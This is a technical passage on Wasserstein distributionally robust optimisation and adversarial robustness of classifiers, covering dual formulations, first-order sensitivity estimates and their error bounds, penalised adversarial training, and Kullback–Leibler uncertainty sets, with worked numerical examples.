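Kuhn and colleagues give a full proof based on this concavity, which they credit to Zhang, Yang and Gao. They assume that δ is positive, that the expected loss under P is finite, and that the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps.

### λ as a price for moving data

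When the attacker moves a data point from x to x′, the net gain is the rise in the loss minus a penalty of λ‖x′ − x‖ᵖ, where λ is the multiplier. When λ is large, nearly every point stays close to its original position, and points move further as λ falls. Blanchet and Murthy show that if the optimal λ is positive, any worst-case plan uses the whole budget. If it is zero, the budget is more than large enough for the attacker to move all the mass to where the loss is highest.

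Blanchet and Murthy also analyse a loss that equals 1 on a closed set and 0 elsewhere. When that set consists of the inputs a classifier gets wrong, the expected loss is the error rate. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest misclassified input. Moving x there gives a loss of 1 and a penalty of λd(x)ᵖ, so the inner supremum is the larger of 1 − λd(x)ᵖ and 0. The attacker moves points with d(x)ᵖ below 1/λ and leaves those above it alone.

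For example, suppose four images lie at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 from an error, with p = 2 and δ = 1. The squared movements may total at most 4. Moving the first two images uses 1.25, which leaves 2.75, but the third needs 4. The attacker can therefore move only 69% of the third image's mass, and the worst-case error rate is (1 + 1 + 0.69)/4 ≈ 67%. The optimal multiplier is λ = ¼, at which the penalty for moving the third image equals the gain. The dual gives the same answer: ¼ + (0.94 + 0.75 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.67.

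Only one image is split here. Gao and Kleywegt prove more generally that with N data points, if any distribution attains the worst case, then one with at most N + 1 points does. They also note that a greedy procedure solves problems of this kind. The calculation is easy once the distances are known, but they are hard to find for a deep network.

### How the price relates to the slope

The optimal price also determines the slope of V. By the envelope theorem, we can differentiate the dual with respect to δ while holding λ at its optimal value. Only the term λδᵖ depends on δ, so wherever V has a derivative,

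V′(δ) = pλδ^(p−1).

As δ shrinks, V′(δ) approaches the sensitivity Υ. (Concavity in δᵖ prevents the slope from oscillating on the way.) For small budgets, then,

λ ≈ Υ / ( pδ^(p−1) ).

At p = 2 this is Υ/(2δ), the same value as in the previous section's linearised penalty calculation. When p is above 1, the multiplier goes to infinity as δ goes to zero, because the first small movements add very little to δᵖ.

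We can test the approximation on the loss x² with standard normal data and p = 2. For λ > 1, the expression x′² − λ(x′ − x)² is largest at x′ = λx/(λ − 1), where it equals λx²/(λ − 1). Since E[X²] = 1, the dual problem is to minimise

λδ² + λ/(λ − 1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (λ − 1)² = 1/δ², so λ = 1 + 1/δ. At δ = 0.1, the exact value of λ is 11, and the estimate from Υ = 2 is 2/(2 × 0.1) = 10. The slope formula gives 2 × 11 × 0.1 = 2.2, which matches the derivative of (1 + δ)² at δ = 0.1.

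A 9% error in λ has little effect on the dual value. At λ = 10 the dual expression is 0.1 + 10/9 ≈ 1.211, compared with the exact worst case of 1.21. The expression is flat around its minimum, so a rough λ can give a tight upper bound. The first-order estimate, 1.20, is also close but isn't an upper bound.

### When the exact problem is tractable

The dual is useful in practice only if we can solve the inner maximisations. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe the earlier approach to Wasserstein problems as global optimisation of a non-convex problem, which took a lot of computation and might still miss the optimum. They show that for p = 1 the worst case is often the solution of a finite convex program, for which standard solvers reliably find the global optimum.

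The main condition is that the loss is the maximum of finitely many functions, each concave in the data. For each piece, the inner problem is to maximise a concave function minus a multiple of a distance, and this difference is also concave. With N data points and K pieces, this gives NK concave problems linked by a single λ. If the pieces are affine (linear plus a constant), movements are measured in the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm, and the data have simple limits such as a range for each pixel, the whole problem becomes a linear program.

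For example, the hinge loss of a linear classifier, max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩) with label y equal to 1 or −1, has two affine pieces. Suppose the data may move anywhere. If λ is below ‖θ‖∗, the loss minus the penalty for moving a point grows without limit as the point moves in the worst direction, so the supremum is infinite. If λ is at least ‖θ‖∗, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty. The optimal λ is therefore ‖θ‖∗, and V(δ) = V(0) + δ‖θ‖∗ at every budget. Kuhn and colleagues give the same kind of formula for any convex loss whose rate of change is bounded, again with p = 1 and unrestricted data. Linearising is exact in these cases if we use the largest slope of the loss, although the average gradient at the data points can be smaller.

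A convex loss minus a multiple of a distance is in general neither convex nor concave, so convexity in the data is not enough by itself. For the loss x² with p = 1, the supremum is infinite for every λ, and the worst-case loss is also infinite.

The modeller can also choose θ and λ together, since both are minimised. If the loss is convex in θ, the combined problem is convex. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (Hsieh and Gan, 2025) extends Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's setting to data observed with noise of a known distribution, and derives a convex program for it. The modeller can solve the finite programs with a general convex solver or a dedicated library such as skwdro, whose documentation page *What is WDRO?* introduces the problem through linear regression.

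Size can still be an obstacle. For a two-class hinge loss on 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's general program has about 614 million variables. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a reformulation can also belong to a harder class of problems than the non-robust original. One alternative they describe, the cutting-plane method, solves the problem for a finite list of data values, searches for the value that most violates a constraint, adds it to the list and repeats. In practice this often takes few rounds, but the guaranteed upper limit on rounds grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Each round also requires a global search over possible data values, which is hard when the model is a neural network.

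### The penalised method for neural networks

A deep network's loss is generally not concave in the image, even after subtracting a small penalty, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. The computed average of the suprema is then too low, and the result may no longer be an upper bound on V(δ). Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst movement is NP-hard for networks built from max(u, 0), so nobody expects a fast method that works for every such network.

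Their way around this is to give up control of the budget. They fix λ and train the network to minimise

E_P[ sup over x′ of ( f(x′, θ) − λ‖x′ − X‖₂² ) ].

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the image changes by at most L times the distance moved. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction, while the penalty curves downwards by 2λ. If λ exceeds L/2, the difference is strongly concave: it has a single maximum, and gradient ascent approaches it quickly. (The paper states the condition as λ ≥ L, because it scales the movement cost differently.)

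Each training step starts from an unaltered image x and takes 15 gradient steps to approximate the best x′. It then updates θ using the ordinary gradient of the loss at x′. By the same envelope argument as before, this doesn't require differentiating x′ with respect to θ. Under their smoothness assumptions, Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges at the usual rate for smooth non-convex problems, up to a fixed error from solving the inner problem inexactly. They recommend smooth activation functions over max(u, 0), which has a kink and therefore no finite L.

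Since λ ≈ Υ/(2δ), the condition λ > L/2 means roughly δ < Υ/L. The method therefore works best when the budget is small and the gradients are large relative to the curvature. A linear estimate also works well under these conditions.

### What the certificate guarantees

The trained network comes with a certificate. For any budget δ, its worst-case loss is at most

λδ² + E_P[ sup over x′ of ( f(x′, θ) − λ‖x′ − X‖₂² ) ].

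The certificate is the upper bound that the dual gives for the chosen λ. It is exact when δ² equals the average squared distance that points move in the inner maximisations, and too high for other values of δ. For the loss x² with λ = 11, the certificate is 11δ² + 1.1. At δ = 0.1 it equals the exact value, 1.21. At δ = 0.2 it is 1.54, while the true worst case is 1.44.

Sinha and colleagues also extend the certificate from the training data to the true distribution by adding a term for sampling error. They concede that this version may be too large to be useful in security-critical applications, and their plots omit the term. Without it, the certificate can be computed on a test set, but it then covers only shifts from that set.

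Concavity is also hard to verify. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature at each training point, but they describe this check as approximate because the curvature may be greater nearby. In their experiment on handwritten digits, with λ ≈ 0.37, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. A certificate for that network therefore relies on gradient ascent having found the true maximum for the other 2%. They acknowledge that for large budgets, which need a small λ, their method becomes a heuristic like its competitors. It matched or outperformed those competitors against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

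### Which budget does a fixed λ represent?

Bai and colleagues object that a fixed λ may be optimal for some budget but is not guaranteed to be even nearly optimal for the one the modeller has in mind. Under the approximation with p = 2, a fixed λ corresponds to a budget of about Υ/(2λ), which is proportional to the current network's sensitivity. If training halves Υ, it also roughly halves the budget the network is training against.

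For a quadratic loss, δ can be computed exactly from λ. With λ = 11, δ is 0.1 for the loss x². It rises to 0.375 for the loss 3x², because the same movement increases that loss three times as much.

This objection seems right, but the modeller can meet it with some extra work. The derivative of the dual expression with respect to λ is δᵖ minus the average p-th power of the movements, so the modeller can raise λ when the images move too far on average and lower it when they move too little. This adjustment has to continue as θ changes during training, and it may push λ below the level at which the inner problem is concave, in which case the guarantee is lost. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem in their comparisons by training with a fixed λ, measuring the average squared movement, and giving the competing methods the corresponding budget.

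Another limitation is that the concavity argument works for squared Euclidean distance but not for squared ℓ∞ distance, and ℓ∞ is the usual norm for images. If one pixel has already changed by 0.03, changing another by 0.02 doesn't increase the ℓ∞ distance. The penalty has no curvature in that direction, so no λ, however large, is guaranteed to make the inner problem concave.

### Counting gradient passes

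The table gives the approximate computation for one training step, counted in gradient passes. A gradient pass runs a batch of images forwards through the network and then backwards to obtain a gradient.

| Method | Passes to move the data | Passes to update θ | Control of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | None |
| Penalised method, fixed λ (Sinha and colleagues) | 15 | 1 | Indirect, through λ |
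| Multi-step pointwise attack (Sinha and colleagues' comparison) | 15 | 1 | Limit for each image |
| Multi-step order-2 attack (Bai and colleagues) | 20, plus the cost of estimating Υ | About 1 | Limit on the average |
| One shift from the linear estimate | 1 | 1 | Limit on the average |

The penalised method takes about as much computation as training on multi-step pointwise attacks, but it also provides the certificate. Sinha and colleagues report that their training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, similar to other adversarial methods. The linear estimate replaces the 15 or 20 passes with one. If the modeller adds δΥ to the training loss instead of shifting the images, each step also takes a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary step, but the software must differentiate the size of a gradient with respect to θ.

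Finite p requires additional computation, because Υ is an average over the whole data set and changes whenever θ does. In their fine-tuning method, Bai and colleagues re-estimate Υ for each batch from a random 10% of the training set, or 4,000 images. With batches of 128 images, for example, this would take about 31 further passes, more than the attack itself. A method based on the linear estimate takes little computation only if it computes Υ on few images or updates it rarely.

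The saving is larger when the network is fixed and the modeller only wants to know V(δ). On 10,000 test images, the linear estimate takes 10,000 image gradients, while solving the dual with 15 ascent steps and ten trial values of λ takes 1.5 million. Once Υ is known, the linear estimate can be computed for any small budget without more gradients, whereas solving the dual requires a new λ for each budget.

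A modeller can also combine the two methods by computing Υ, setting λ to Υ/(pδ^(p−1)) and running the inner maximisations once, which takes 150,000 further gradients in this example. If the ascent finds the true maxima, the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If that bound is far from V(0) + δΥ, the linear estimate may be unreliable at that δ.

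## How large is the approximation error, and what does it depend on?

The slope theorem states that V(δ) = V(0) + δΥ + o(δ), where o(δ) is an error that vanishes faster than δ. For any tolerance proportional to δ, such as 1% of δ, the error stays within it once the budget δ is small enough. The theorem doesn't specify how small, so it gives no bound on the error at a fixed δ such as 8/255.

With one data point at 0, the loss f(x) = x + Kx² and a pointwise attacker, the worst-case loss is δ + Kδ², while the first-order estimate is δ for every K. At δ = 0.01 the estimate is therefore 0.01, but the worst-case loss is 0.0101 if K = 1 and 0.11 if K = 1,000. The error can also shrink more slowly than δ². For the loss x + |x|^1.5, the error is δ^1.5, which at δ = 0.01 is 10% of the estimate, compared with 1% for x + x².

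For a fixed model, the error depends mainly on how quickly the gradient changes near the data and on how far the order p lets an attacker move individual points.

### A bound that holds at every budget

The simplest guarantee comes from Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Suppose that p = 2, that the data may move anywhere, and that the gradient, measured in the dual norm, changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then, for every δ,

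|V(δ) − V(0) − δΥ| ≤ Lδ².

Under this assumption, f(x + z) differs from its linear approximation f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), z⟩ by at most L‖z‖²/2. The mean square of the movements is at most δ², so the linear approximation is wrong by at most Lδ²/2 on average. Therefore no attacker can gain more than δΥ + Lδ²/2, and the shift from the proof of the slope theorem gains at least δΥ − Lδ²/2. The constant in this error bound is half of Gao's. The argument also covers every p above 2, because the mean square of the movements is still at most δ². For the loss x² with normal data, L = 2, so the bound is δ², which equals the error found earlier.

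The error is at most a fraction Lδ/(2Υ) of the correction δΥ. It stays below 10% of the correction as long as δ is below Υ/(5L). The error could reach half the correction at δ = Υ/L, which is roughly the largest budget at which the guarantee for the penalised method of Sinha and colleagues holds.

Gao and colleagues had earlier proved a more flexible version for reference distributions with finitely many data points. They assume that there is a number κ between 0 and 1 (1 included) and a function h such that

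‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖∗ ≤ h(x) ‖x′ − x‖^κ.

If p > κ + 1 and the data may move anywhere, their proof limits the error to

δ^(1+κ) ( E_P[ h(X)^s ] )^(1/s), where s = p/(p − κ − 1).

At p = κ + 1, the average becomes the largest value of h at any data point. With κ = 1 and p = 2, the bound has the same form as Gao's. A smaller κ allows rougher gradients, as with |x|^1.5, where κ = ½, but makes the error larger. h may also differ between data points, so for larger p a few points with fast-changing gradients increase the bound less. The later version of the paper, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2018), notes that many problems don't satisfy the smoothness or convexity assumptions of such results, and develops a theory based on more general measures of how much the loss varies.

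These bounds are hard to use for a deep network because nobody knows L. L must be at least as large as the gradient's fastest rate of change at any point an attacker could reach, and an upper limit derived from the network's weights is usually far too high.

They are more useful for sampling error, where the budget shrinks as data accumulates. Gao shows that, for p between 1 and 2 and under suitable conditions, a radius of about 1/√n (up to logarithmic factors) is enough for the worst-case loss around n data points to exceed the true loss, apart from a term of order 1/n. At p = 2, the error of the linear estimate is then also of order 1/n, so replacing V(δ) with the estimate adds very little error. With 50,000 images, 1/√n is about 0.0045 and 1/n is 0.00002. This argument doesn't apply to an adversarial budget, which doesn't shrink with the data.

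### Curvature, the order p and the tails of the data

Bartl and colleagues give a sharper upper bound for small budgets when p > 2. It uses the curvature of the loss at the data points only. Let λ(x) be the largest value of ½ zᵀ∇²f(x)z over movements z of size 1, where ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the data. For Euclidean movements, λ(x) is the largest eigenvalue of half the Hessian. Then

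V(δ) ≤ V(0) + δΥ + δ² ( E_P[ λ(X)^r ] )^(1/r) + o(δ²), where r = p/(p − 2),

and negative values of λ count as zero. The proof follows the upper bound for the slope, with one more term in the expansion of the loss. A movement Z raises the loss by at most about ‖∇f(X)‖∗‖Z‖ + λ(X)‖Z‖². Hölder's inequality limits the average of the first term to δΥ and the average of the second to the δ² term above.

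The order p affects the error through r, which falls from infinity to 1 as p rises from 2 to infinity. Suppose one data point in a hundred has λ = 50 and the loss has no curvature at the others. For a pointwise attacker (p = ∞), r = 1 and the coefficient of δ² is the average of λ, 0.5. The coefficient is 5 at p = 4 and about 10.8 at p = 3, and it approaches 50 as p falls towards 2. An attacker with a small p can put most of the budget on the one point where the loss curves upwards, so a single high-curvature image can greatly affect the error at p = 2 but has almost no effect at p = ∞.

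The tails of the data matter if the curvature grows away from the centre. Bartl and colleagues allow the Hessian to grow like |x|^(p−2), in which case its r-th power grows like |x|ᵖ and has a finite average. Take f(x) = x⁴ with p = 4, and let m be the fourth root of E[X⁴]. The exact worst case is (m + δ)⁴, which expands to

m⁴ + 4m³δ + 6m²δ² + …,

and the bound gives exactly these first three terms. For standard normal data E[X⁴] = 3, and at δ = 0.1 the exact value is 4.02, the first-order estimate is 3.91 and the estimate with the δ² term is also about 4.02. For data with the same variance but E[X⁴] = 30, the coefficient of δ² rises from 10.4 to 32.9.

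Bartl and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the first-order estimate is quite accurate for small δ when the coefficient of δ² is of the same order of magnitude as Υ. This seems right, but the bound has its own o(δ²) remainder, so it too gives no guarantee at a fixed budget. The bound is also one-sided. If the loss flattens out as the data move, the first-order estimate is too high, and λ does not measure by how much. For the loss x − x² with a single data point at 0 and a pointwise attacker, the estimate is δ, while the true value is δ − δ² up to δ = ½ and ¼ beyond that.

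### Why the formula fails at p = 1

At p = 1 the conjugate exponent is infinite, so the formula for the slope becomes the largest gradient at any data point. Bartl and colleagues show with a small example that this can be wrong. Let f(x) = x², restrict valid data points to the interval [−1, 1], and put all the mass at 0. The gradient there is 0, so the formula gives a slope of 0, but the true slope is 1. An attacker with budget δ can move a share δ of the mass to 1. The average distance moved is δ, which uses the whole budget, and the expected loss rises from 0 to δ.

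In general, at p = 1 an attacker with budget δ can move a share δ/D of the mass a distance D. If the loss is higher by R at the destination, the gain is δR/D, which is proportional to δ however small δ is. The loss far from the data therefore affects the slope. With finitely many data points in a bounded region, the slope at p = 1 is the largest value of (f(x′) − f(x))/‖x′ − x‖ over data points x and other valid points x′. In the example this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1.

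When p exceeds 1, long jumps use much more of the budget. Moving a share s of the mass a distance D uses sDᵖ out of δᵖ, so the largest possible share is (δ/D)ᵖ and the gain is R(δ/D)ᵖ. This gain shrinks faster than δ as δ goes to zero. In CIFAR-10, any two images are at most 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. With δ = 8/255, an attacker could replace 3.1% of the images completely at p = 1, but only 0.1% at p = 2. If each replacement raised the loss by 10, the expected loss would rise by 0.31 at p = 1 and by 0.01 at p = 2.

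Jumps still affect the error when p is between 1 and 2. If no point can move further than D, then ‖z‖² is at most D^(2−p)‖z‖ᵖ. By the argument behind Gao's bound, no attacker can exceed the estimate by more than (L/2)D^(2−p)δᵖ. The example attains this limit. With L = 2 and D = 1, its exact worst case is δᵖ for p up to 2 and δ² for larger p. At δ = 0.1, that is 0.1 for p = 1, about 0.032 for p = 1.5, and 0.01 for p of 2 or more. So even for a smooth loss, p must be at least 2 for the error to be second-order.

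At p = 1, a safe replacement for the formula is the upper bound V(0) + δG on V(δ), where G is the fastest rate at which the loss can change anywhere. Gao shows that this bound is exact if the data may move without limit and the loss's rate of change, measured along straight lines from some point, approaches G far away. Gao and colleagues show that the largest gradient at the data points converges to G as the data set grows, if the true distribution has a continuous density. Their proof also needs this density to give some probability to regions where the loss is nearly as steep as G. With enough data, the formula at p = 1 therefore becomes correct, but in 3,072 dimensions a sample is unlikely to come near the steepest region.

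The bound V(0) + δG also holds for every p above 1, because the average distance moved is still at most δ. When only G is available, the estimate can therefore be too low by up to (G − Υ)δ, which is of the same order as the correction.

### Losses that are flat at the data

In the same example, the gradient is zero. For p ≥ 2 the slope formula is correct, since V(δ) = δ² has slope 0 at zero budget. But the first-order estimate then stays at V(0) for every budget, so its error is the entire increase in worst-case loss, δ².

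If the gradient is zero at every data point, the δ² term of Bartl and colleagues becomes the leading term, and for p > 2 an attacker can achieve it. The attacker moves each point in the direction in which the loss curves upwards most, and moves points with more curvature further. The gradient is zero in this way for models that fit their training data perfectly under the squared error, so the slope can't be used to distinguish them. If two such models have λ = 1 and λ = 100 at every training point, their worst-case losses at δ = 0.1 are 0.01 and 1, ignoring terms beyond δ².

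Sauldubois points to a related case in work by Fiechtner and Blanchet, who replace the loss with the regret, which is a model's loss minus the loss of the best model for the same distribution. At the model that minimises the average training loss, the first-order sensitivity of the worst-case regret is zero, so any useful expansion must start at second order.

Classification losses are rarely exactly flat, but they can be nearly flat. Consider again a linear classifier with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. An image with a margin of 10 has a loss of about 0.00005. If the dual norm of the weights is 400, which for 3,072 inputs and ℓ∞ movements means an average absolute weight of 0.13, a pointwise attacker with δ = 8/255 can lower the margin by 12.5. The classifier then gets the image wrong, and the loss rises to about 2.6. The first-order estimate is only 0.0006, because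 the gradient at the original image is very small.

The estimate can therefore understate the fragility of confident predictions, because the loss is nearly flat at large margins even when the margin itself changes quickly with the image. This is hard to notice in an average over images, because the images that are already difficult for the classifier dominate Υ.

### Kinks

The slope formula can fail when a data point sits exactly on a kink, as in the earlier example max(x, 0). Bai and colleagues assume only that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Since max(x, 0) satisfies this, their assumption is not enough to guarantee the formula.

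For a finite data set and p above 1, the loss has to be differentiable only at the data points. Elsewhere it may have kinks or even discontinuities, provided it stays below some multiple of 1 + |x|ᵖ. Differentiability keeps the loss close to its linear approximation for moves shorter than some small distance ρ, and with finitely many points one ρ works for all of them. Longer moves add a gain of order δᵖ at most, which is negligible compared with δ when δ is small, because p is above 1. The first-order term therefore depends only on the gradients at the data points.

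The kinks do affect the range of budgets over which the estimate is good. Suppose the gradient size jumps by K at a distance ρ from a data point, as in the loss K·max(x − ρ, 0) with the data point at 0. A pointwise attacker gains nothing until δ reaches ρ, and K per unit of distance after that. At p = 2, an attacker does better by splitting the mass, and the best split moves a share δ²/(4ρ²) to distance 2ρ. This raises the expected loss by Kδ²/(4ρ) for δ up to 2ρ. The increase is quadratic in δ, like the effect of curvature, and is larger when the kink is closer to the data point.

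A large network contains many thousands of these units, so a typical image probably lies very close to some kink. But crossing one kink usually changes the gradient only slightly, and the error depends on how much the gradient changes in total as the image moves a distance δ, much as it does in a smooth network. The distance to the nearest kink is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the estimate. The Hessian is also a poor guide, because a network built from max(u, 0) is linear in the image between kinks, so its Hessian contains no information about the kinks that a movement would cross.

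If the reference distribution has a density, a small amount of mass always lies close to a kink. In one dimension, a share proportional to δ lies within δ of the kink, and the linear approximation is wrong by order δ there, so the total error is of order δ². The call option studied by Obłój and by Bartl and colleagues is an example, since its payoff has a kink at the agreed price. Bartl and colleagues plot its exact worst-case price against the first-order estimate, for p = 2 with the mean held fixed.

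In the exact worst case, an attacker pushes up the highest fraction m of outcomes and pushes the others down to keep the mean fixed, which gains δ√(m(1 − m)). The first-order estimate sets m to the fraction of outcomes that already lie above the agreed price, about 16%. At a budget of 0.1, or 10% of today's share price, the best choice is to push up about 23%, because some outcomes just below the agreed price can then cross it. The ordinary price is 0.0215, the worst-case price is 0.0611, and the estimate is 0.0577, so the estimate misses about 8% of the increase.

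The estimate can be exact even when the loss has a kink. For a fixed portfolio, Bartl and colleagues observe that this is true of expected shortfall at p = 1 and p = 2, where the estimate has slope |z|/α^(1/p). The expected shortfall of a sum is at most the sum of the expected shortfalls, and by Hölder's inequality the expected shortfall of the change in loss is at most |z|δ/α^(1/p), so the worst-case increase can't exceed that amount. Pushing the worst outcomes further out by equal amounts reaches this limit at every budget δ. The same reasoning works for any p.

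### The exact second-order term

An upper bound can be loose, because the direction in which the loss curves most need not be the direction in which an attacker wants to go. Sauldubois derives the second-order term exactly. For an expected loss with one-dimensional data it reads

V(δ) = V(0) + δΥ + (δ²/2) E_P[ f″(X) T(X)² ] + o(δ²),

where T is the worst-case shift from the proof of the slope theorem. In several dimensions, TᵀΔT with Δ = ∇²f(X) takes the place of f″T². The curvature now counts only in the direction of the gradient, and it counts with its sign, so the term is negative where the loss flattens out.

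T is still good enough even though the best shift changes as the budget grows. Suppose the best shift is δ(T + δS) for some correction S. The correction would change the first-order gain by δ² E[f′(X)S(X)], but this term is zero because T already uses the whole budget, so S can only redistribute it, and T was chosen so that redistributing the budget gains nothing to first order. Re-optimising the model brings no first-order gain for the same reason.

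The theorem has strong assumptions:

- The reference distribution has no atoms (single points with positive probability), which excludes every finite data set.
- The order p is above 2, and the loss is twice continuously differentiable with limited growth.
- The loss is strongly concave in the data, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount.
- The gradient stays above some positive size at almost every data point.

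Concavity ensures that the shift satisfying the first-order conditions is the best one. The condition on the gradient is there because the formula for S divides by |T|^(p−2), which goes to zero where the gradient does.

Few losses in machine learning satisfy the third condition. The logistic loss of a linear classifier and the squared error are both convex in the data. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The loss x² with normal data and p = 2 violates the last three, but T(x) = x in that case and the formula still gives the exact error, (δ²/2) E[2X²] = δ². The formula also gives the correct term, 6m²δ², for x⁴ at p = 4.

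Even a correct second-order term can stop being useful at a modest budget δ. One example has a single data point at the origin of a plane, a pointwise attacker with Euclidean movements, and the loss x₁ + 5x₂². The gradient at the origin points along x₁, where the loss has no curvature, so the second-order term is zero. Up to δ = 0.1, the worst-case loss is exactly δ. Beyond that, the attacker does better by moving partly along x₂, and the worst-case loss becomes 5δ² + 0.05. At δ = 0.3 this is 0.50, while the first- and second-order estimates are both 0.30 and the bound of Bartl and colleagues is 0.75.

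Sauldubois's result also suggests a check on the linear estimate. Where the result holds, the expected loss on the shifted data, E[f(X + δT(X))], agrees with V(δ) up to an error smaller than δ². Computing this loss takes one additional forward pass per image and no second derivatives. Because the shifted data lie within the budget (after clipping pixel values to the valid range), the shifted loss is also a lower bound on V(δ), whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold. If it is well above V(0) + δΥ, the estimate must be too low. For the confident image with a margin of 10, the shifted loss is 2.6 and the estimate is 0.0006, so the check would reveal the problem. It cannot detect the turn towards x₂ in the last example, and it fails when all the gradients are zero, since T is then undefined.

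### Numerical tests

Sauldubois compares the expansions with a numerical solution for two-dimensional data and an objective that is non-linear in the distribution, the average of a function F(X, E[f(X)]). The numerical solution comes from a neural network that maps each data point to its displacement and is trained to maximise the objective within the budget. The linear estimate differs clearly from this solution once the radius exceeds 0.25, while the second-order expansion with an explicit shift (T plus its first correction) remains a good approximation. Maximising the full quadratic expansion over all shifts is more accurate still, but takes at least as long as solving the original problem.

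The value 0.25 is specific to this objective and its units, so it doesn't carry over to pixel values. The comparison also depends on the neural solver having found the true worst case. The solver tries only shifts that the attacker could use, so its answer can be below the worst case but, apart from numerical error, cannot exceed it.

The expansion also speeds up the solver. Sauldubois starts the network from the explicit second-order shift instead of from random weights, so training only has to correct the expansion's error. Starting from random weights takes much longer on average over 25 random seeds. This may be the most practical use of the second-order formula, because a poor starting point slows training but doesn't bias the answer.

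Bai and colleagues compare the first-order estimate with the worst-case loss for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in two settings. They use two networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist attacks. The networks have the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, but were trained differently.

| Threat | Loss | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (p = ∞), ℓ∞ movements | Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label | 1/255 to 10/255 |
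| Distributional (p = 2), ℓ₂ movements | Rectified difference of logits ratio | 1/16 to 10/16 |

The rectified loss in the second setting ranges from −1 to 0. It rises as a correctly classified image approaches the decision boundary, where it has a kink, and stays at 0 once the image is misclassified. The linear estimate keeps rising with δ, so at large enough budgets it must be too high for this loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit and can grow much faster than the rate given by its gradient, as with the confident image above, so the estimate is more likely to be too low for cross-entropy.

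Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute V(δ) exactly for such networks, so they must compare the estimate with the loss under an attack. If the attacked loss is above the estimate, the estimate is too low. If it is below, either the estimate is too high or the attack has missed the worst case, and the comparison doesn't show which.

The choice of networks also favours the estimate, because training against attacks tends to smooth the loss around the data, which keeps the error small. An ordinary network's gradients usually change much more over the same distance, so good agreement for these two classifiers up to 10/255 or 10/16 would be weak evidence about an ordinary one. Training can also adapt a network to the linear estimate, which causes separate errors that tests on a fixed network do not measure.

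## How does the estimate change with the set of distributions considered?

The slope of the worst-case loss depends on what the uncertainty set lets an attacker do. In a Wasserstein ball, the attacker moves data points, so the slope measures how steep the loss is at those points. The slope is different if the attacker can only change the weights of the data points, has to preserve their mean, or can't see the future.

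### Changing the weights of the data

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how far one distribution's weights differ from another's. If Q gives each x a weight L(x) times its weight under P, the divergence is

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ log L(X) ] = E_P[ L(X) log L(X) ].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is zero when Q equals P, and infinite when Q puts mass where P has none. Suppose P gives two data points weight ½ each. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.020. Changing them half as much, to 0.55 and 0.45, gives about 0.005. Near P the divergence grows with the square of the change, so a ball of radius δ² allows changes of order δ.

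Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proved that the worst-case loss over this ball is

V(δ) = E_P[f] + δ √(2 Var_P f) + (δ²/3) κ₃ / Var_P f + O(δ³),

where κ₃ = E_P[ (f − E_P[f])³ ] is the third central moment of the loss. The slope is the square root of twice the variance. If the two data points have losses 0 and 1, the variance is ¼ and the slope is about 0.71. At δ² = 0.020 the first-order estimate is 0.600, and the exact worst case is 0.6.

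The proof reduces the search over distributions to a search over one number. Lam replaces the limit on the divergence with a price α per unit, so that the attacker maximises E_P[fL] − αE_P[L log L]. At the best weights, shifting a little mass from one point to another gains nothing, so f(x) − α log L(x) is the same at every point. With β = 1/α, this means

L(x) = e^(βf(x)) / E_P[ e^(βf(X)) ].

Only β remains to be chosen. Let ψ(β) = log E_P[e^(βf(X))]. The expected loss under the new weights is ψ′(β), and the divergence is βψ′(β) − ψ(β). For small β these are approximately

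ψ′(β) ≈ E_P[f] + β Var_P f and βψ′(β) − ψ(β) ≈ ½β² Var_P f.

Setting the divergence equal to δ² gives β ≈ δ√(2/Var_P f), and the expected loss then rises by δ√(2 Var_P f). Keeping one more term in each expansion gives the δ² term. This shortcut is usually unavailable for a Wasserstein ball because the form of the exact worst-case distribution is unknown.

Bartl and colleagues quote Lam's expansion but call κ₃ the kurtosis, which is based on fourth powers. Lam's definition is the right one. For example, if the loss is exponentially distributed with mean 1, its variance is 1, its κ₃ is 2 and its kurtosis is 9. At δ = 0.1, the exact worst case is 1.148. The expansion gives 1.148 with κ₃ and 1.171 with the kurtosis.

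Lam assumes that the loss is not constant and that E_P[e^(βf)] is finite for β near zero. Bounded losses satisfy the second condition, but heavy-tailed ones may not. For the loss x⁴ with normal data, the worst-case expected loss is infinite over a KL ball for every positive δ, but finite over a Wasserstein ball of order 4. Bartl and colleagues see this as a disadvantage of KL balls in econometrics, where data often have heavy tails.

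### Steep losses and spread-out losses

The two slopes can differ a lot for the same loss. Take f(x) = sin(10x), with x uniform over one period. The variance of the loss is ½, so the KL slope is 1. The Wasserstein slope at p = 2 is the root mean square of the gradient 10cos(10x), which is 10/√2 ≈ 7.1. For sin(100x), the Wasserstein slope is 71, but the KL slope is still 1 because the loss takes the same values with the same probabilities.

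A Wasserstein budget has the same units as x, while a KL budget has none, so changing the units of x rescales only the Wasserstein slope. The ratio of the two slopes therefore doesn't show that the Wasserstein ball is seven times as severe.

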